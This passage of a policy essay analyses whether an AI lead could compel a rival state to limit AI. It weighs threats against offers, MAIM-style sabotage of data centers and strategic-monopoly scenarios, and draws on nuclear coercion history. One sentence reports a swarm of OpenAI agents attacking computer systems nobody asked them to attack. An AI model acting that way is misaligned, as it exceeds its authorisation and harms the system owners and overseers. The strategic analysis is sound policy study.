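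It would also help to know how much Beijing will sacrifice for safety when no foreign government demands it. Zhou notes that three leading Chinese AI companies publish their models' weights, the files that let anyone run them, and charge a fraction of American prices for their services. This strategy brings China international influence, and China would lose some of it by stopping the release of a dangerous model. If the government stopped such a release anyway, that would be stronger evidence that it fears losing control of AI than anything in *Qiushi*.

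## Which AI lead, if any, could compel a rival

No state has yet had an AI lead large enough to test whether it could compel a rival, so the evidence consists of arguments and analogies about technology that mostly doesn't exist. Several people who favor using a lead run or have worked for American AI companies, which would gain from policies that hold back Chinese competitors. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but the arguments may still be right.

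### Plans for using a lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed the best-known plan in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", would build up its AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would threaten adversaries with its military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei hoped the coalition would grow until its worst adversaries were isolated and it was in their interest to "give up competing with democracies" rather than fight a superior enemy. He did not say what giving up would involve, but it sounds closest to a one-sided cap.

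Amodei still wants democracies to lead, but he now asks for something different from China. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he worried that if the United States and China were evenly matched, both would have every reason to keep advancing AI. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares a country three years behind in AI to a medieval army of swordsmen facing World War II Marines. In it, he again proposes a coalition that would make joining attractive and staying out disadvantageous.

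By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down, because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, but only after accounting for how hard it is to check compliance. According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In November, Amodei (2026) restated the goal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as coordinating with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls.

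Coordination is a much milder demand than giving up the competition, but Beijing doesn't seem to see it that way. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then matter as much as the 20 or 30 years of technology that separated the American-led coalition from Iraq in 1991, when the coalition destroyed over 3,000 tanks and lost 31. Once the United States was clearly going to win the race, it would offer to share the peaceful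 benefits of superintelligence with China and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. China would agree because it would know it could not win.

The Gulf War shows that a technological lead can win a war against a country without nuclear weapons, but not that such a lead makes the other side give in beforehand. Iraq refused the American ultimatum, and the coalition then retook Kuwait by force.

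The promise of noninterference is also weak. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that anything the United States did before gaining a decisive lead would bind it afterwards, because international pressure would no longer work on it. The United States could build the leading AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule, but Delaney thinks it might not want to restrict itself so tightly. China would also need a way to check that the AI had the rule. Its leaders have some reason for suspicion, since Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI should help "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

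The physicist Max Tegmark rejects racing for a lead. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that developers will probably build artificial general intelligence before anyone knows how to control it. If so, the contest is a "suicide race", which both sides lose as soon as either finishes. He adds that a Western race would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would cut corners on safety. He wants each country to set its own safety standards, allow AI tools that people can control, and hold back anything more general until its developer can show that it is safe.

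If Tegmark is right, the leader would have no usable threat, because it could not rely on its own weapons. The rival would also have a selfish reason to accept a mutual limit, whether or not it was threatened. But Tegmark's objection depends on how hard AI is to control, and Amodei and Aschenbrenner are more hopeful about that. It also leaves open whether a lead would compel a rival if the leader did keep control.

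### Four kinds of lead

What a lead could do depends on what it consists of. Bauschard argues that, in the AI race in general, a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. The table applies the model of the target's choice to four kinds of lead, from least to most threatening.

| Kind of lead | Chance that the leader uses force | Damage it could do | Chance that force ends the program | Rival's fear of exploitation |
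|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better models only | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Rises if the rival expects more to follow |
| Large economic and conventional military gains | Rises, but nuclear retaliation still limits it | Much greater | Higher for big data centers | Rises |
| Ability to disable particular systems | Rises if attacks are cheap and kill few people | Great, but perhaps brief | Higher while the weaknesses last | Rises sharply if nuclear forces seem exposed |
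| Ability to remove the secure second strike | Much higher, if the leader trusts its own systems | Close to unlimited | High | Very high |

The United States already has the first kind of lead, which is the least useful for coercion and may not last. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if AI improves military power gradually, other states can run their own projects and roughly keep up.

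Economic and conventional military gains would do more to help a leader compel a rival. Amodei imagines a data center with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, of whom 10 million could work on drone manufacture and another 10 million on weapons research. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year, enough to pay for billions of drones. A leader with such an economy could survive a trade war that would cripple its rival, and its conventional forces could destroy exposed data centers. But the rival could still respond with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader can subdue others in many ways but nuclear deterrence still works.

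The 2026 war with Iran offers limited evidence of how much AI helps conventional forces. Ferguson (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the Pentagon said it had struck over 2,000 targets in four days, with AI helping to find them. Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, thinks press reports exaggerated AI's role. He adds that the rapid strikes used up scarce munitions and that AI provided no good way to counter Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz. A much richer state leading in AI could build more munitions, but the strait is a harder problem because a few mines and drones were enough to frighten off shipping.

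The third kind of lead would let the leader disable particular systems, such as power grids, military networks or the rival's own data centers. A hint of this came in 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Ferguson cites the argument that such models give attackers an advantage in the short run, since an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must find and fix them all. A cyberattack that shut down data centers without killing anyone would also be easier to order than a missile strike, so the threat of a cyberattack would be more credible.

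The advantage might be short-lived. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months, and Ferguson thought a rival American model might already have done so. A state told to shut down its AI program could reasonably stall for a year to see whether the leader still had its advantage. The damage from an attack might also be temporary. Engineers can restart a data center and restore a model from a copy, so the leader would have to repeat the attack for as long as it wanted the program shut.

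The most extreme lead would remove the rival's secure second-strike capability. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including sensors that make the ocean "transparent" to reveal missile submarines, AI that finds every mobile launcher, and missile defenses good enough to stop any missiles that survive a first strike. They call the result a "strategic monopoly". Aschenbrenner adds swarms of mouse-sized drones that would find and sabotage nuclear weapons on the ground.

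Delaney thinks such an attack is unlikely to succeed completely, even with an early superintelligence. Nuclear command systems can run on networks with no outside connection, and dozens of warheads might survive. If a rival has 500 warheads and an attack destroys 95 percent of them, 25 are left. If missile defenses then stop 80 percent of those, five get through. As Katzke and Futerman point out, the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk a major city to do so. The leader also can't test the whole system without starting the war.

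Delaney distinguishes two kinds of dominance. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage has almost no chance of failing to get what it wants. A leader with an "overwhelming" advantage can also get it while suffering almost no harm. A leader that would certainly win but might lose five cities has only a decisive advantage, so it may hesitate to attack, and the rival knows this.

### What the model implies

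Suppose the rival would lose 100 by dismantling its AI program, including losses it expects later, and an attack would do 30 in damage, not counting the loss of the program. These numbers are arbitrary.

| Chance that the leader uses force | Chance that force ends the program | Expected punishment | Punishment needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 21 | 86 | Refuses |
| 70% | 90% | 21 | 37 | Refuses |
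| 95% | 20% | 28.5 | 81 | Refuses |
| 95% | 90% | 28.5 | 14.5 | Complies |

The first row might describe a leader with strong conventional forces, facing a rival with nuclear weapons and a dispersed program. The second is roughly a decisive advantage that would still harm the leader to use. The attack would probably work, but the rival sees a 30 percent chance that it never comes, which is enough to make refusal worthwhile. In the third row, the leader will almost certainly attack but will probably fail to end the program. The rival complies only when force is both nearly certain and very likely to work.

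That last case is close to brute force. A rival that refuses has about an 86 percent chance of losing its program anyway, so its consent adds little to what the leader could take by force. Consent would still save the leader from having to attack, and the leader might want inspectors to look for copied models and hidden chips, which it can't find by bombing.

The rival's distrust also matters less in this case. Fear of exploitation could raise its loss from complying from 100 to 196, and it would still give in, because resisting would protect so little. When the leader is weaker, its threat is already too weak to compel the rival, and the same fear means an even stronger threat is needed.

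A state with a smaller lead could still compel its rival to meet a smaller demand. If complying meant a loss of only 20 for the rival, the leader in the first row would need a punishment of about 17, which is less than the expected punishment of 21. Salib (2026) makes a similar proposal in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, arguing that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. This approach reduces what China would lose by complying instead of relying on ever more force. But China can also restrict trade, as it showed with rare earths in 2025, and that would make the threat costly to carry out.

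### Secrets, surprises and cheap attacks

The model assumes that the rival knows what the leader can do. The rival may not know this if the leader has AI-based weapons, and revealing such a weapon can let the rival defend against it. Suppose the leader in the last row proves its power by using part of it, and the rival then fixes enough weaknesses to cut the chance of losing its program from 90 to 70 percent. The punishment needed rises from 14.5 to 33.5, above the expected 28.5, so the rival refuses. Staying silent is also risky, because a rival that wrongly believes its missiles are safe may refuse a demand it would otherwise have accepted and end up in a war.

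How serious this is depends on the weapon. A software flaw is useless once the other side repairs it. But Aschenbrenner imagines factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and a leader could display those without losing much, though the rival would start looking for a way around them. Tracking submarines falls in between. If the leader proved that it knew where a rival's submarines were, the rival could reroute them or rely more on other missiles.

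A leader can also show that it is good at finding weaknesses without revealing all the ones it knows. Anthropic did this with Mythos, although not to threaten anyone. It described a few of the flaws Mythos had found, which gave every government reason to think there were more. But it also gave over 50 organizations access to the model, including the Linux Foundation. Linux runs most of the world's servers, so any resulting repairs would tend to protect Chinese systems as well as American ones.

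A sudden breakthrough might avoid part of this problem by leaving the rival no time to adapt, as in the surprise cases in Downes and Glaser's study of nuclear threats. Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely and thinks progress has been too steady for a surprise to be likely. However, many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and Delaney acknowledges that this could leave China unprepared. Even then, a government that had just discovered its vulnerability would have little basis for trusting the leading state's assurances, because it would have no record of how that state behaves with such power.

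AI could also let the leader attack with so little sacrifice that its attacks would be weak evidence of its resolve, as Pfundstein Chamberlain argues about American air strikes. This matters most when the leader needs to keep up the pressure, for example by shutting down a power grid every few weeks until the rival gives in. It matters much less if the first attack would end the program, because the leader would not need to persist. This is therefore a bigger problem for the third kind of lead than for the fourth.

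### What the weaker side can do first

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival that sees another state nearing a decisive lead in AI would sabotage that state's AI projects, and that the prospect of sabotage should stop any state from trying for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to attacking data centers with missiles. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them.

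Under MAIM, the weaker side coerces the stronger one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as deterrence, but telling the leading state to stop a project already under way would be compellence, which is usually harder. Their historical examples also give limited support for coercion by the weaker side. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program. In both cases the stronger side would have struck the weaker one, which went on to get the bomb.

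Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and estimates how likely each is, assuming that the ones before it are true.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research | Even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence |
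| China then sabotages American AI, delaying it by at least six months | 60% | China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty | China would fear escalation, and no clear line marks when to act |
| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | Its public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | It might move AI development underground, or think China was bluffing |

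Multiplying the estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would hold back American AI. The estimates are one analyst's judgments. Lowering each by ten points would reduce the result to 15 percent, and raising each by ten points would increase it to 39 percent.

Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about the other side's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war. A state that reached superintelligence first might also be able to block the attack. Worst of all, each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and a misreading could start a war that neither wanted. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because peace then rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM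 depends on a constant threat to attack first. He proposes that both countries promise not to strike each other's AI, and that they disperse and protect their systems so that a strike would achieve little.

These objections are strongest against missile strikes. Delaney notes that computing power is still very concentrated, which makes it easier to sabotage than Mazarr's hundreds of targets suggest. Delaney also notes that states already carry out cyberattacks on each other. A threat doesn't need a precise trigger, either. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down one of its aircraft, and it is probably more careful as a result.

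A simple example shows why quiet sabotage is more likely than open attack. Suppose the rival thinks it has a 60 percent chance of a loss worth 100 if it does nothing. Sabotage that halves this chance reduces its expected loss by 30. The rival will go ahead if it expects retaliation to do less than 30 in harm, which might be true of a cyberattack that the leader could not confidently trace. A missile strike on American soil would probably provoke a far more harmful response.

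In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman consider what would follow if an AI lead really could break nuclear deterrence. Those who want the United States to race assume that the first state with superintelligence will be able to dominate the others. If so, rivals should see the American project as a threat to their existence, and they have reason to attack while they still can. They might attack only data centers and chip factories, hoping that fear of nuclear war would also restrain the American response. Katzke and Futerman see three exceptions, though they consider the third close to impossible for a project of this size: the rivals don't understand what is at stake, the rivals think they can win the race themselves, or the leader keeps the project secret.

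Aschenbrenner partly agrees. He expects each side to have a strong incentive to disable the other's computing clusters before it is too late, and his proposed deal is meant partly to prevent a last-ditch attack. Ferguson thinks China might act over Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China could begin by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, leaving the United States to decide whether to resist.

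The trap is a good argument against assuming that a leader could build a decisive advantage in peace, but it is weaker as a prediction. A rival may be unsure that the danger is real until it is too late to act, and attacking a nuclear power is a desperate step. China might also prefer to follow closely behind by copying or stealing American models, as long as it believed this would keep the gap small. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. According to Ferguson, the company wants to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. If the United States secured such a lead, China would have less reason to rely on copying or theft and more reason to consider sabotage.

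Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other was holding back too, and it races only because it can't be sure. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a way to verify restraint could achieve more than a bigger lead. But their conclusion requires both governments to see superintelligence as dangerous even to the winner. A government confident that it could control the technology might still prefer to win.

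### The best case for a lead that compels

The best case for coercion starts when AI automates AI research. The leader's AI then improves faster than the rival can copy it, and within a year or two the leader can find nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons, stop the few it misses, and shut down the rival's data centers with little loss to itself. The leader reaches this point before the rival decides to attack, shows enough of its power to be believed, and demands only limits on AI, leaving the rival's government and territory alone. The rival's government concludes that it will lose its AI program either way and accepts the limits.

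Some historical evidence supports this. In Haun's data, all nine states that he judged unable to resist gave in, although the demands threatened their survival. Some of them had good reason to distrust the coercer and later lost their independence, which suggests that hopelessness can outweigh distrust. But none of them had nuclear weapons, and Haun's judgment of who could resist is one of the weaker parts of his study.

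The speed of AI progress is probably the main point in dispute. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that superintelligence would arrive through a thousand small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would let one country disarm another. By September, Amodei reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. That makes a fast and widening lead easier to imagine than when Mazarr wrote. But military power wouldn't necessarily change as quickly, because the leader would still have to build the sensors and interceptors, deploy them around the world and trust them to work the first time, while a nuclear-armed rival watched.

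## Whether offers succeed where threats fail

A leader whose AI advantage is too small to compel a rival could offer it something instead, such as money, access to the leader's models or limits on the leader's own program. An offer avoids some of the problems of a threat, but the rival still has to believe that the leader will keep its promise.

### How an offer differs from a threat

Baldwin argued in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971) that promises and threats work differently in practice, even though a reward of 30 for complying gives a target the same incentive on paper as a punishment of 30 for refusing. The burden on the sender is greatest when a promise succeeds, because the sender then has to deliver the reward, or when a threat fails, because the sender then has to carry it out or back down.

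Suppose the sender would lose 30 units by either rewarding the target for complying or punishing it for refusing. If the target has an 80 percent chance of complying, the sender's expected loss is 24 from a promise and 6 from a threat. If the chance is only 20 percent, these figures are reversed. Offers therefore carry a smaller expected loss than threats when the target will probably refuse, as a rival told to give up its AI program probably would.

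The same asymmetry may explain why governments tend to make large threats and small offers. A government that isn't sure of success loses little by making a threat bigger, since it hopes never to carry it out. A bigger offer is more likely to succeed, so the government is more likely to have to deliver it, and has more to deliver.

Baldwin also thought that threats tend to cause fear and resistance, partly in reaction to the threat itself rather than the demand. He thought promises tend to cause hope and make the target more willing to cooperate on other matters. An offer doesn't by itself make the sender look more dangerous, so it avoids the assurance dilemma. But Baldwin took many of these ideas from psychology and presented them as hypotheses that political scientists still had to test.

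An offer can also make conceding less humiliating, because the target's government can call the concession a trade. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that states caught seeking nuclear weapons comply more readily if they can deny ever having broken the rules, which is easier when the technology also has peaceful uses. AI has so many civilian uses that a government could stop a military project and say it had never had one.

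Whether something counts as a reward depends on what the target expected. A worker who expected a $200 bonus will be disappointed with $100. A sender can also impose a harm and then offer to end it as a reward. In Baldwin's example, a man in a boat starts rocking it, then offers to stop if the other passenger will row. Iran's sanctions relief under the 2015 nuclear deal was a reward of this kind. An American offer to lift the chip controls on China would be similar, and Beijing might not see it as generous.

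### Adding offers to the model

In the model of the target's choice, complying costs the target V, which includes the later exploitation it fears. Let b be the benefit the leader promises and a the chance, as the target sees it, that the leader delivers. If there is no threat, the target accepts when

a·b ≥ V

In the table, the thing demanded is again worth 20 to the target and later exploitation would cost it 90.

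| Offer | Chance of later exploitation (r) | Cost of complying (V) | Chance of delivery (a) | Benefit promised (b) | Expected benefit (a·b) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target distrusts the leader | 30% | 47 | 50% | 40 | 20 | Refuses |
| Leader doubles the benefit | 30% | 47 | 50% | 80 | 40 | Refuses |
| Leader gives better assurances instead | 5% | 24.5 | 70% | 40 | 28 | Accepts |

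A target this distrustful would need a promised benefit of at least 94, so doubling the original 40 to 80 isn't enough. Better assurances succeed with the original 40, mostly because they reduce the target's fear, which lowers the cost of complying by 22.5. They raise the expected benefit by only 8.

The numbers are arbitrary, and real assurances may be harder to find than money. The model also assumes that some benefit is large enough to make up for the loss. That may be false for a survival demand, because a ruler who expects to lose power after complying would not expect to benefit from the reward.

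### What research on inducements finds

Offers of aid have a fairly good record. In *The trouble with carrots*, Drezner (1999) drew on a list of 191 occasions between 1950 and 1992 when the United States used economic or military aid to seek a concession. It offered aid in 68 of them, and 51 of those offers (75 percent) succeeded. The success rate was 87 percent with democracies and 66 percent with other governments. Drezner argues that this is because democracies can make more believable promises and find it harder to hide cheating.

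The compellent threats Sechser studied succeeded only 41 percent of the time, but comparing them with offers is unfair to threats because the demands were probably very different. In one of Drezner's examples of a successful offer, the United States promised Haiti $5 million for airport facilities in return for its vote to expel Cuba from the Organization of American States, a concession that didn't make Haiti less able to defend itself.

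Offers have often failed when the demand was more like giving up an AI program. North Vietnam turned down a secret American offer of massive aid in return for ending the war. Russia would not return the Kuril Islands to Japan in exchange for aid, and Pakistan refused American aid offered on the condition that it not test nuclear weapons. But Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan gave up the nuclear weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union, partly in return for American money.

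Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, studied how states seeking nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012 responded to foreign pressure and offers. Lasting commitments to cooperate were the most effective way to get them to reverse course, while coercive policies were the most likely to speed up their programs. Petrovics argues that a state's choice of policy reveals its intentions. An energy agreement suggests that the state offering it is friendly, while sanctions suggest that the state imposing them is dangerous, which gives the target another reason to want the bomb.

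The study counts even a small step back as a reversal, so its results are weaker evidence on whether an offer can end a program. States may also offer lasting cooperation mainly to governments they already get along with. Petrovics accounts for other influences on nuclear programs, but some of those governments may have backed down anyway.

The target's domestic politics may matter too. In *The Logic of Positive Engagement*, Nincic distinguishes offers that buy a concession from offers that gradually change what the regime wants by helping domestic groups that profit from foreign trade and investment. Both should work best when a regime is losing support and needs new allies. In the 1980s the United States gave Iraq intelligence and over a billion dollars in credit guarantees, partly to encourage restraint on weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein, who was secure at home, kept his weapons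 programs and invaded Kuwait in 1990.

By this reasoning, China would be a hard case, since the Communist Party has no obvious need of foreign help to stay in power. Davis gives more reason for hope in *Threats and Promises*, arguing that promises work best on states trying to avoid a loss. If Beijing is developing frontier AI mainly because it fears falling behind, an offer that protected it from the consequences might succeed. If it is instead pursuing the gains it expects from winning, the leading state would have to offer far more.

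### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In 1993, international inspectors asked to see North Korean sites they suspected of producing plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. The United States threatened sanctions, and President Clinton warned that developing nuclear weapons would mean the end of North Korea. In June 1994, the United States, Japan and South Korea pledged to impose sanctions, and American warships moved toward the region.

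Drezner estimates that sanctions by Japan alone would have cost North Korea at least 3.6 percent of its GDP, and a wider embargo almost 7 percent. North Korea still held out. Its leaders feared that inspectors would collect information about the country's defenses, and that the demand to open its nuclear sites would be the first of many.

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to dismantle its existing reactors, which were well suited to making plutonium, and eventually to admit inspectors everywhere. In return it would get two reactors of a less dangerous type, fuel oil until they were ready, and better diplomatic and trade relations. The package would cost about $5 billion, and South Korea and Japan would pay much of it. Drezner calls it a second-best choice for the United States, which accepted it because sanctions might have led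 to a war that could kill 80,000 to 100,000 American soldiers.

The North Korean case doesn't clearly show that the offer succeeded where threats had failed. North Korea had been hinting since 1993 that it would accept a package deal, which suggests that the threats weren't needed to get it to negotiate. But it also seemed ready to make some concessions under the threat of sanctions, so pressure may have affected the terms.

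A government that trusts the coercer may give in to a threat that an enemy would resist. In the mid-1970s, South Korea was trying to buy a plant that could have produced plutonium for a bomb. The United States threatened to cut off loans and nuclear exports, and South Korea canceled the purchase in January 1976. Losing the loans and guarantees would have cost it about 3.4 percent of its GNP, less than North Korea risked in 1994. South Korea could safely give in because it did not fear the United States and relied on American protection.

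Neither side kept the Agreed Framework very well. By the end of 1998 the United States had held back some fuel and failed to lift trade barriers, while North Korea was threatening to restart its program. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

The two sides made the exchange in stages, which limited what each could lose. North Korea didn't have to allow the most revealing inspections until around the turn of the century, and it kept the reactors it was supposed to dismantle until the new ones were well advanced. This made the deal easier to accept but also easier to abandon. Still, the deal stopped North Korea from making plutonium at its main site for about eight years. A similar deal might be worthwhile for a state that wanted to slow a rival's AI program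 for a few years, but it would be a poor way to end the program permanently.

Libya's deal lasted longer but ended worse for the ruler who made it. Nincic argues that Muammar Qaddafi gave up his weapons programs in 2003 because Libya's economy was failing and he needed foreign investment, and points out that the negotiations began years before the invasion of Iraq. When NATO bombed Libya in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the bargain had been a trick to disarm the country before attacking it. The statement is weak evidence of what North Korea's leaders learned, since they already had nuclear weapons and wanted a justification for keeping them.

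### What would keep the leader paying

A leader that has gotten what it wanted has a reason to stop making the concessions it promised in return. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) explains that a deal can still hold because the other state would start building weapons if the concessions stopped.

Suppose a weapons program would be worth 50 a year to the rival but cost it 30 a year to run, for a gain of 20. The program would also harm the leader by 50 a year. If the leader pays the rival 30 a year not to build, the rival gets 30 instead of 20, and the leader loses 30 instead of 50. If the leader stops paying, the rival builds and the leader loses 50 a year.

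The deal works only while the rival can still build. If it loses that ability, the leader can stop paying and save 30 a year. According to Stanford's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), a state that expects to lose the ability to build weapons later may decide to build them now. An offer in return for dismantling an AI program has the same weakness, because the leader can stop paying once the program is gone. If the rival only pauses and keeps its engineers and data centers, it can enforce the deal by restarting when payments stop.

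AI also makes such a bargain harder. In the example, both states can gain because the rival saves the 30 it would have spent on weapons. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) call AI disarmament a nonstarter because a state that gives up AI also loses its benefits for science, medicine and the economy.

If the rival's program also earned 40 a year from civilian uses, the rival would gain 60 a year in total from building it. The leader would pay at most 50 to prevent that, so no cash payment would satisfy both. But if the leader could supply the same civilian benefits at almost no cost to itself, by letting the rival use its models, a payment of 30 would again be enough, because the rival would get 70 in total instead of the 60 from building. This is probably the best argument for including access to AI in an offer, but it creates a new problem because the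 rival's companies would depend on models the leader controls.

Bas and Coe argue that a state is most likely to make a deal over nuclear weapons when its program is rudimentary or seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, and a state that expects one will refuse an early offer and keep working. China, whose models McGuire put eight months behind American ones, is well past the rudimentary stage and may expect a better offer if it waits. In Bas and Coe's theory, the threat of immediate war enforces a late deal, but that threat would be much less believable against China, which has nuclear weapons.

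### What a leader could offer for limits on AI

Several writers have suggested what the United States could offer China or other states. The proposals differ mainly in how much those states would still depend on the United States afterwards.

| Offer | Does the rival depend on the leader? | Can the leader take it back? | What could make the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and technology | For future deliveries | Only what it has not yet delivered | Payment in stages, or a fund that a third party controls |
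| Controlled access to models | Almost entirely | At any time | The rival's ability to restart its own program |
| Joint laboratory | Less, if the rival holds its own copies and chips | Future cooperation, but not models already shared | Shared staff, and no better laboratory elsewhere |
| Mutual cap | Very little | Yes, by breaking the cap | Inspection, and each side's ability to resume |

*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Benefits such as money, medical technology or monitored use of a model leave the balance of power roughly as it was. Sharing power makes the other state significantly stronger, for example by giving it unmonitored access to the best models or a say in how the leading state uses them. The essay argues that benefits alone probably would not persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, because China could get little in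 return for stopping if the United States broke the deal.

The essay suggests several ways to make the promise more believable. China could halt part of its program without dismantling it, and restart if the United States cheated. Each side could put valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it broke the agreement. Small, reversible steps could come before large ones. But the essay also warns that these methods may stop working if one state could break any agreement with little consequence. If so, the leader's promises are most believable while its lead is still modest, when the rival also has the least reason to make large concessions.

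China Books Review's *Before parity*, from spring 2026, proposes a much smaller trade. In return for Chinese restraint, important Chinese companies could have Anthropic's model Mythos check their software for weaknesses. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, with a limit on how much the companies could use the model. The United States could end the access at any time but couldn't undo the repairs, so the benefit would be unusually hard to take back. However, Chinese companies would have to show American engineers the flaws in their systems, a risk similar to the one North Korea feared in showing inspectors its defenses.

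The same article proposes that when either country's AI model passes an agreed level of capability, the other country should get time to strengthen its defenses. The promise is reciprocal, so it would help China now and the United States if China took the lead. A state that feels less exposed to attack has less reason to fear exploitation, and the theoretical model suggests that reducing this fear can matter more than offering a bigger payment.

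Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would share far more. They propose merging a leading American AI company with a Chinese one, with both governments directing their AI investments into it. The laboratory would train one model and produce a version for each country. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the United States could bring China up to its own level at once. If the two countries only promised to share, either could secretly keep a better model for itself. Goldstein and Salib think the joint laboratory would prevent this because it would have the best staff and the most computing power in the world, so no secret project could beat it.

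They also want the two countries to split the computing power for running models about equally, because a model is of little use to a state that can't run many copies of it. This would be an enormous concession by the United States. If China produces 2 units of AI computing power for every 100 from American firms, as McGuire estimates, an equal split would give each country 51. Once the chips were in China, the United States could not easily get them back.

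A joint laboratory could therefore be quite a believable offer to China, because China would have so much of the benefit from the start. It is harder to see why the United States would make the offer. By accepting equality with China, it would give up the lead it was supposed to be bargaining with. The secrecy problem would also remain to some extent, since inspectors would still have to make sure that neither country was building a rival laboratory.

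A mutual cap requires less of both sides because each keeps its own program and offers the other restraint instead of a payment. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) describes two measures that would help a cap succeed, though it doesn't propose one. The United States would reassure Beijing that it doesn't intend to undermine the Communist Party's authority, and each country would verify the other's commitments, probably by tracking the use of computing power. Brundage and Werner cite as a precedent the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

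If one side breaks a mutual cap, the other can resume too, so neither has to trust the other completely. But this protects a side only if it discovers the violation in time. If the United States could gain a decisive lead within six months of breaking the cap, and China needed six months to notice, China's right to resume would give it little protection. China could reasonably fear this because the United States has a large advantage in chips. A cap might have to cover stocks of chips as well as training, and inspections would have to find violations quickly.

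China's nuclear forces could make any of these offers easier for China to accept, because they limit how far the leader could exploit it afterwards. The leader could strengthen its offer by agreeing not to use AI to threaten those forces, for example by limiting systems that track missile submarines. Such a promise would be hard to verify, and the leader's military might object to giving up an advantage it could need in a war.

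### The case against making offers

An offer may encourage other states to cause trouble so that somebody will pay them to stop. Baldwin observed that people blackmail the rich and not the poor. North Korea's request for reactors and trade, made after it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, looks like an example. The danger seems smaller with AI, because a frontier program is too expensive for most states to start as a bluff. China already has one and has good economic reasons to keep it, so the hope of payment would not have created the problem. But if the United States paid China generously, other countries with promising programs might ask for the same.

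The benefit may also make the rival stronger. Before the First World War, France refused to lend money to Germany for this reason. Drezner concludes that states are most reluctant to offer inducements to their adversaries, even though adversaries are the most likely to prefer an inducement to giving in to a threat. Offering China advanced chips in exchange for AI restraint would be especially risky, because China could use them to train the systems it had promised not to build. Medical technology or help with computer security would be safer, though both would still free Chinese money for other uses.

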